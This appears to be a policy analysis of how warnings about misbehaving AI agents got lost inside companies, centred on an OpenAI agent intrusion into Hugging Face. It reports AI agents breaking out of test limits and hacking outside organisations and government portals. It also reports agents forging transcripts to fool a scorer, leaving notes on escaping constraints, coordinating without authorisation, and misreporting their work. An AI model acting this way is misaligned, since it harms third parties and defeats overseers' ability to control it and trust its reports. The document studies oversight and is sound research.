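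The researchers could not read all the transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, to search and summarise them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small experiments.

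These limits matter more for the agents' motives than for the basic timeline. The intrusion and its dates are not in serious doubt, because Hugging Face detected the breach independently and found evidence pointing to OpenAI's systems.

### What people inside OpenAI told reporters

Unnamed sources gave Reuters an earlier account, which The Straits Times published on 24 July in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Three said OpenAI's technology had behaved strangely before the intrusion. In one case, they said, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. One source said monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was connected to the attack on Hugging Face.

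An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. The technical report later confirmed that agents had left notes on internal infrastructure, although OpenAI describes these as messages to other agents or a kind of external memory. The July tests ran without misalignment monitors, but the separate claim that monitors had been disconnected still rests on one anonymous source.

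According to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, the sources also said that OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until staff found evidence of the escape in internal logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. This is consistent with OpenAI's own date for the alert, 19 July.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites media reports suggesting that someone had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to incidents of this kind. If such a warning reached people who could change the training and they went ahead anyway, the classification would change, because they would have overruled the warning and better reporting would not have helped. This second-hand mention does not establish that this happened.

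### Misaligned agents or poor management

OpenAI attributes the intrusion largely to misalignment. In its blog post, it names four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. It also says it ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject this emphasis in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, an article accompanying a report published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. They argue that a model has no independent intent, and that people are responsible for the processes and decisions that produce its outputs. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which regulators can hold a company accountable.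 They warn that an investigation that begins with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence.

They present the case as 64 days of operational failure, from the May sighting to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down a last copy of the research model's family. This chronology highlights decisions that are easy to miss among the technical details, but some of its claims go beyond the evidence. It describes the May signs as "ignored", although OpenAI has not said what the team did about them. It also places about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the June board, but Wijk and colleagues counted these on the board that agents started on 8 July. The on-call staff who let the June test continue may have seen a much smaller board.

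Newport had made a similar argument in July in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*. He thought OpenAI had set the agents up to hack, so he blamed the company's sloppiness rather than a rogue agent. Later evidence counts against his premise. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw in its target, and that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was accurate if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI had intended, rather than a model with malicious goals.

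The evidence supports both explanations. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This supports Nguyen and colleagues, because it means OpenAI had effective precautions and did not apply them. But agents on the same message board made different choices. Of 533 active during the attack, more than 90% soon joined in, while some agents refused. The test conditions alone do not explain that difference, and some of the behaviour had become more common during training.

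Management failures still explain the seven weeks before the intrusion better than misalignment does. Misalignment accounts for what the May team and the June responders saw, but not for why the leaders of incident response didn't hear about it. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of the misalignment. Calling the agents misaligned also doesn't excuse OpenAI, which trained them and chose the conditions of the test.

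Whether the case is called misalignment or mismanagement affects where investigators look. The agents' transcripts can show why they attacked Hugging Face, but the reasons for the advice of 27 June would be in staff messages, meeting notes and the memories of the people on call. Investigators may never ask for those if they treat the case only as misalignment, but they may miss a tendency that the next model could inherit if they treat it only as mismanagement.

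The most useful evidence on how the warnings failed would be whatever the May team wrote, the name of the person the on-call staff advised in June, and the approval for the restart on 7 July. Several public bodies may be able to obtain this evidence. Nguyen and colleagues' article of 3 November lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, but cites no findings from them. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals. Most of what it has disclosed about them is in the technical report.

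## Findings that did reach the leaders

The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion seem to have stopped well below OpenAI's chief executive. Several other cases from 2022 to 2026, including some in which leaders heard the warning, help show how much filtering can explain.

### GPT-4o: testers' doubts and users' approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This was a mild form of misalignment, because OpenAI's specification for its models discourages sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained its decisions in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

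Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the experienced staff who had spent time talking to it said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

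OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". The people who made the decision knew that testers had doubts and overruled them. OpenAI does not name these people or say whether they heard from the testers directly or read a summary. If a tester had written a page of worrying examples and the decision-makers saw only "slightly off", the testers' concerns would also have been softened.

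The larger mistake seems to have been how OpenAI interpreted the users' approval. People may like a model because it helps them or because it flatters them, so their approval was weak evidence against sycophancy. OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, as part of the update's training and as one of the measures in its trials.

Suppose a manager thought there was a 10% chance that the update was sycophantic. A sycophantic model would do well in the user trial 90% of the time, and a sound one 70% of the time. Testers would find a sycophantic model "off" 60% of the time, and a sound one 20% of the time. The good trial result should then raise the manager's estimate slightly, to 12.5%, and the testers' doubts should raise it further, to 30%. On these figures, the good trial result does not offset the testers' doubts. A manager who thought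 it did would make that mistake even with a perfect report of both results.

OpenAI's rules also made the testers' doubts easy to set aside. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It tested for deception and false statements too, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the trial results look good.

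### Two warnings that changed a release

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it asked Apollo Research to test an early version for sabotage. Apollo advised against deploying that version because it schemed and deceived so often (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment.

Anthropic trained the model further instead of releasing the version that Apollo had tested. It attributed much of the early versions' bad behaviour to their readiness to follow harmful instructions. But it did not ask Apollo to test the final model, so the evidence that the problem had largely gone came from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic might have made the same changes without Apollo, because its staff had also seen bad behaviour in early versions.

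In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, and misreported what it had done in some tests. OpenAI gave up a more capable product, since the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that it "didn't quite meet" the company's bar. OpenAI plans to look for the cause and to use the same base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

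The finding clearly reached someone who could stop the release, but press coverage does not identify that person or describe what they read, so the decision shows little about OpenAI's reporting chain. At the time, OpenAI had just paused other work on its most capable models after an agent slipped past its network restrictions, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. Leaders under that much scrutiny might act on a finding they would otherwise have discounted. Jain also said that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which leaves open what evidence would stop OpenAI from using such a model internally.

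Both warnings were more definite than the one about GPT-4o. Apollo recommended a decision, and OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with an earlier model, but the description of GPT-4o as "slightly off" included neither a recommendation nor a measurement. Three cases are too few to show that definite warnings are more likely to lead to action. The stakes also differed, and managers may be more willing to block a deceptive agent than a chatbot with an odd tone.

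### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

Executives can know about a problem when their board does not. Helen Toner was one of the directors who voted to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. In May 2024 she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

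Bret Taylor, the chair of the new board, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for it. In *The Economist*, he and fellow director Larry Summers rejected the former directors' claims and wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. If so, executives may not have thought the launch important enough to take to the board. Even on Toner's account, the board missed news of a product decision rather than evidence that a model was misaligned.

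The test of GPT-4 in India is closer to filtering. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, writes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that Microsoft tested the unreleased model there without waiting for approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. By her account, OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned the test during the meeting. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India, then confirmed to the *New York Times* that it had used an early version without the safety board's review.

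Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

Either Altman and Brockman knew that Microsoft had skipped the review and withheld this from the board, or the news had stopped somewhere below them. In both cases, the directors would have gone home uninformed if the employee in the corridor had not gone around the two men. Much of this history comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, although Microsoft's confirmation supports the main fact about India. Nobody has shown that the review would have found GPT-4 to be misaligned.

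### Breaches found by searching old records

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion nine days earlier. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, later said that after the Hugging Face intrusion the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none, KBC reported in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

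A similar search probably uncovered the three breaches, although the timing is only circumstantial evidence of this. If so, the evidence had been in the transcripts since April, but there was no finding to filter until someone read them. This case would be classified differently if a tester had seen one of the breaches in April and mistaken it for a normal part of a hacking exercise.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI discovered the breach later, when it looked back through its records. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

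Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions" of agent runs. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for most or all of the first 55 days. The company then held the finding for at least 29 more days. According to Fortune (2026), the European Union's AI Act allows 15 days for reporting serious incidents to its AI Office, and two days for the most severe. Australia had no equivalent deadline for AI-related cyber incidents.

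OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the 29-day delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He agreed that OpenAI should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information. KBC reports that Kwon also said staff saw the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. This was a form of reframing, because staff treated an AI agent's intrusion into a government system as a software flaw for security staff to discuss.

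The email that OpenAI eventually sent described a "security vulnerability", though it also explained that an OpenAI model had exploited it. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia read it the next day and took until 15 September to confirm that the flaw existed. Meanwhile, the agency's chief information security officer told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". The prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email, so some of the delay in reaching ministers arose inside the Australian government.

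It is unclear when Altman learned of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that he met Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, in September. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach. If Altman knew by then, he contributed to the delay. If he did not, OpenAI's chief executive had gone about three weeks or more without hearing of an intrusion into a foreign government's system. Kwon's remark that staff saw a technical problem makes the second possibility plausible but does not prove it.

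Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident. OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

### Which cases filtering explains

| Case | Best classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Overruled | Proof that testers gave a stronger warning than the decision-makers received |
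| Claude Opus 4 | Received and acted on | Proof that Anthropic's leaders saw only a softened version of Apollo's advice |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Received and acted on | Proof that staff had held back the findings for weeks |
| ChatGPT launch | Board not told of a product decision | Proof that executives also held back evidence of misalignment |
| GPT-4 test in India | Withheld from the board | Proof that an executive had told the directors earlier |
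| Anthropic's three breaches | Probably unseen until July | A message or alert about one of them from before the search |
| Medicare, before OpenAI's review | Probably unseen | A message or alert from June or July |
| Medicare, from 12 August | Delayed and partly reframed | Very little, since Kwon acknowledged the delay |

Filtering therefore explains the India case and the last month of the Medicare case. Immediate notification on 12 August would have cut the Medicare case's 84 days by only about a third. OpenAI could have shortened the rest only by detecting the breach sooner.

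These cases cannot show how common filtering is, because a finding that vanished completely would not become a public case. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia. In September 2026, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune. Representative Pat Ryan said he and his colleague Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the company had refused to answer.

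Suppose that staff at AI companies make 100 serious findings. Forty reach decision-makers intact, and the companies disclose half of those. The other sixty do not reach them intact, and only six of these ever become public. Outsiders would then know of 26 cases, and the reporting chain would have worked in 20 of them, or 77%, compared with 40% of all cases.

Investigated disasters such as Challenger bias the sample the other way, toward lost warnings, because investigators find warnings that would have stayed unknown if nothing had gone wrong.

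OpenAI may be able to produce a better sample. It is reviewing agent activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, and has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI could also search staff messages from the time of each incident to find out whether anyone noticed it and who was told. This would reveal some of the lost findings, but not those that people only mentioned aloud or kept to themselves.

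## Ways to carry findings past the middle of the hierarchy

Each remedy addresses only some of the ways findings get lost, and each can fail in its own ways. An anonymous hotline would have done little about OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, because nobody seems to have noticed the breach for most of the 84 days before OpenAI reported it. A hotline might have helped the team that saw agents using a message board in May, but only if fear stopped people from passing the news on.

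| Remedy | Loss it addresses | Common way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent technical authority | Managers relabel or waive a problem to keep to a schedule | Leaders overrule the authority |
| Internal audit | Findings become milder on the way to the board | Auditors find the pattern after the decision |
| Fixed triggers | Staff wait for more evidence | Someone sets the trigger too high or waives it |
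| Anonymous channel | Staff fear the consequences of reporting | Nobody acts on the report |
| Outside evaluators | The whole company gains from a mild reading | The company limits what they see |
| Reports to government | Executives keep a finding inside the company | The legal definition of an incident is too narrow |

### An authority with no schedule to meet

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle's cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement, and it would also decide which events counted as anomalies. Before the Challenger accident, Lawrence Mulloy waived a launch constraint six times while managing the project that had to deliver the boosters. The same project decided that erosion was not an anomaly.

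NASA introduced a version of this in January 2005. Its chief engineer held the authority and delegated parts of it to senior engineers, each responsible for standards and waivers in one specialty. NASA later moved much of this work to the engineering departments of its space centres, which were closer to the hardware but still separate from the shuttle programme.

The reform was tested in June 2006, when Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, listened to their objections and decided to launch. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely.

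In 1986 the officials who approved Challenger's launch never learned of the engineers' objections. Twenty years later, the head of NASA overruled objections to another shuttle launch, but the authority had ensured that he heard them from the two people best placed to make them.

There is less evidence that it made flights safer. All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia returned, but that would happen 80% of the time even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. On the first, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off a part of the tank that NASA had considered removing but kept.

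At an AI company, such an authority could decide whether a model's edits to its own log are a software fault or possible misalignment. The company could also require its approval before restarting a test like ExploitGym. OpenAI's safety teams work under a vice president who is also responsible for research, so they lack the separation that the Board wanted. But a separate authority would know a project less well than the people running it, and might stop work over things they could explain.

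### Auditors who report to the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that labs employ internal auditors to assess how they manage risks. The auditors would report to the board rather than to senior management, so they could tell directors about a problem that executives would prefer to present more gently. Schuett suggested that they could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

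Such a team could have helped OpenAI's earlier board. Keach Hagey describes a discrepancy over the additions to GPT-4. An auditor who routinely checked approvals could have found it without anyone having to accuse Sam Altman.

Auditors could also check for softening by comparing the first observer's account of a finding with the version the board read. Suppose a company has 300 findings and softens one in ten. A random sample of 30 findings would have about a 96% chance of including at least one that was softened, but only a 10% chance of including any particular one. This kind of audit is therefore much better at showing that a company softens findings than at catching one urgent warning.

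Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits, and that audits add friction and depend on auditors who are able and willing to find fault. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate, with support from internal audit or an equivalent. California requires large developers to publish their internal governance practices but does not require an audit.

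### Triggers that leave less to judgement

A fixed trigger specifies in advance which observations staff must escalate, so nobody has to decide whether a weak sign is worth an executive's time. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity, so even in the most severe cases agents could continue for about an hour after a monitor flags them. OpenAI is also building software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert.

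The planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the internal team saw in May. OpenAI also intends to specify who can approve restoring an activity after a pause, which could fill a gap, since it has not explained who approved the restart on 7 July. During training, separate thresholds would determine whether the company contains a problem immediately, corrects it while training continues or waits until the next run.

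These triggers work only if a monitor or a person notices the behaviour. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

False alarms can weaken the rule. Suppose ten severe alerts arrive each day, one in fifty is real, and proving an alert false takes two hours. Nearly every alert would then stop an experiment for 90 minutes, and responders would see a real one about every five days. They might start to call alerts false on weaker evidence to avoid the pause. OpenAI could detect this by having someone else recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts.

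People can also waive a trigger openly. Mulloy's launch constraint was a fixed trigger, but it did not stop any flights. A company could send its board a list of every waiver and who granted it.

### Anonymous reports and California's law

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies that train the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million to give certain employees a way to report serious dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses of wrongdoing.

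The monthly update addresses the belief that reporting is pointless. The quarterly rule requires that "the disclosures and responses", rather than a summary of them, go past middle management to the top of the company. A company that gave its directors only a count of the reports would have trouble showing that it had complied.

A quarter is a long time in AI development, however. The OpenAI team saw the message board around 26 May, and the Hugging Face intrusion began 46 days after that date. If a company shared reports with directors only every 90 days, a report filed on 26 May would have had about an even chance of reaching them before the intrusion.

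The channel also mainly covers catastrophic risks. An employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The tester in the invented log-editing case, who thought there was a 40% chance that a model had learned to hide things, might not know whether this concern qualified.

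LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out further gaps. The law's protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for addressing the risk of certain safety incidents, and it is unclear who belongs to that group. Contractors and outside evaluators are left out. Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to believe their claim to be protected from retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no retaliation case under that part of the law. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules.

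In a lawsuit, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the California law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people with relevant authority inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators, who were central to the October dismissals at OpenAI.

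The best-known evidence on internal reporting comes from other industries. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports from public US companies that used the same hotline provider. Companies with more internal reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and to pay less in fines and settlements. A one-standard-deviation increase in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer lawsuits over the next three years.

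This is a correlation, so the reports may not have prevented the lawsuits. Employees may report more at companies where managers already listen and fix problems, and such companies would probably face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. The researchers could adjust for differences such as size, but not fully for how well a company is run. Many hotline reports also concern workplace conduct, which is easier for an investigator to judge than a model's motives. Still, the study gives directors a reason to be wary of a hotline that receives no reports, because employees may not trust it.

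### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Outside evaluators address the problem that all of a company's employees have some reason to prefer a mild reading of the evidence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still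 need Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The lack of access to architecture may matter most for misalignment, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Reuters cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

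UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in the largest banks. The comparison is generous, since a bank does not choose its regulator. Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

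The four groups in OpenAI's November agreements are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will see training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions, which could let it compare what the monitors caught with how staff responded. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers analyse models during training.

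Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio). Those messages could show how a finding changed as one colleague passed it to another, or why on-call staff let the June test continue. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. thezvi welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

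METR's work on the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much an investigation depends on its terms. Shortly before starting that work, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation would need, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. The table compares that list with the access Wijk and colleagues describe.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
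|---|---|
| To run every model involved | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI selected by keyword searches |
| Staff interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

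OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. They revised their report substantially as a result. Someone who works at the lab for months should have more chances to notice such gaps than a two-day visitor, though evaluators still cannot stop a release.

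### Why the July intrusion may not have been reportable

A duty to report incidents moves findings from executives to a government. The rules differ in how quickly a company must report.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
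| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

A short reporting deadline doesn't help if the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow. The California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the Hugging Face intrusion does not clearly match any of them.

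- Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or unauthorised access to them counts if it results in death or injury. Nobody has reported either in this case.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify, but only if it meets the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury.
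- A model's use of deception against its developer, to subvert controls or monitoring, counts if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour.

The law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exemption when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The agents forged parts of their own transcripts to fool an automated scorer, so a lawyer could argue that the law's fourth definition applies. But the lawyer would also have to show that the forgery was an attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring and that it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so the Californian officials who thought the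 intrusion fell below the threshold had a reasonable case.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants California's SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover what happened to Hugging Face. But a duty to monitor would not alone oblige a company to report what it found.

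Companies must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Officials could then be warned before anything goes wrong, although a summary can leave out the assessors' doubts. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois has gone further by passing the first US law to require third-party safety auditors. An auditor can look for problems that a company has not classed as incidents.

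California can also act without an incident report. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs that its agents had escaped, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* puts it. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The suit could force OpenAI to produce staff messages that would show whether it ignored the signs or missed them, though any answer will come long after the decisions in question.

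### Costs, and losses that no channel repairs

Every added route brings more false alarms, as in the earlier example of four reviewers on parallel routes. A company that opens a hotline, invites evaluators and sets triggers therefore needs more people to investigate the reports, or false alarms will delay the investigation of true ones. When there are several channels, each recipient may also assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

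Secrets also become harder to keep as more people learn them. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. With 20 people, the chance of a leak that year is 18%, and with 100 it is 63%. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access, but strict leak investigations can discourage the conversations that evaluators need. A secure room and agreed lists of confidential topics would reduce the risk and do less harm than forbidding unplanned contact.

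A reporting channel that nobody answers may be worse than none, because it uses up the reporter's effort and gives executives a reason to believe they would have heard about any serious problem. SB 53's monthly updates let the reporter see when a report is being neglected, but a company could write "under review" in every update.

Decision-makers can overrule a warning whatever channel it comes through, although a written record may make them more careful because a court or a board may read it later. Channels also cannot carry a finding that the observer never recognised. If a tester thinks a model edited its log to tidy up, they will not report it to a hotline, and an auditor who traces reported findings will not come across it. The evidence will be found only if someone rereads the transcript with a different question in mind.

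## Should takeover frameworks include what decision-makers know?

A takeover framework uses a few variables, such as how quickly AI systems improve, to sort scenarios in which those systems seize control. Researchers use these frameworks to compare scenarios and identify what each assumes. Most of the variables concern the AI's capabilities, its goals and the pressure to deploy it. The frameworks rarely include whether a lab's leaders would hear about warning signs that their staff had seen.

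### What existing frameworks vary

Three variables are enough to distinguish seven of the best-known takeover scenarios. Speed is whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow gradually. Number is whether one AI system takes over or many do. Alignment covers which unwanted goals the systems pursue and where those goals came from. A system may pursue a badly chosen training objective (outer misalignment) or pick up a different objective during training (inner misalignment). The scenarios range from a single system that becomes superintelligent almost at once to a network of AI-run companies that gradually uses up the resources people need to live.

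Four further variables describe the conditions for a takeover: the human decisions it requires, the strength of competitive pressure, the abilities the AI needs, and how far developers can correct misbehaviour with incremental fixes. Human decisions matter most in slow scenarios. If a takeover lasts years and includes visible accidents, anyone describing the scenario has to explain why people keep deploying the systems. The usual explanation is that the systems earn money or give a military advantage, so people respond inadequately to the warning signs. But leaders may respond inadequately because they never heard of the signs, because they heard that engineers had fixed the problem, or because they understood the danger and went ahead.

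How fixes are reported is particularly important when incremental fixes work for a while and then stop working. Each successful repair encourages people to give the systems more responsibility, until a more capable system fails in a way nobody can repair. Leaders who read "fault found and fixed" will be equally reassured whether the repair changed what the model tends to do or, as in the invented log-editing case, only locked the file.

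Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) examines why anyone would deploy a misaligned system. The decision depends on what decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and on what they expect to gain or lose. The accuracy of their beliefs depends on how hard they have looked for evidence, how good their tools are, how well they reason and whether the AI deceives its testers. For simplicity, Carlsmith treats the decision-makers "as unified". But in a large lab, the people who look for evidence are rarely the people who approve a release, so a lab can test thoroughly and still have badly informed leaders.

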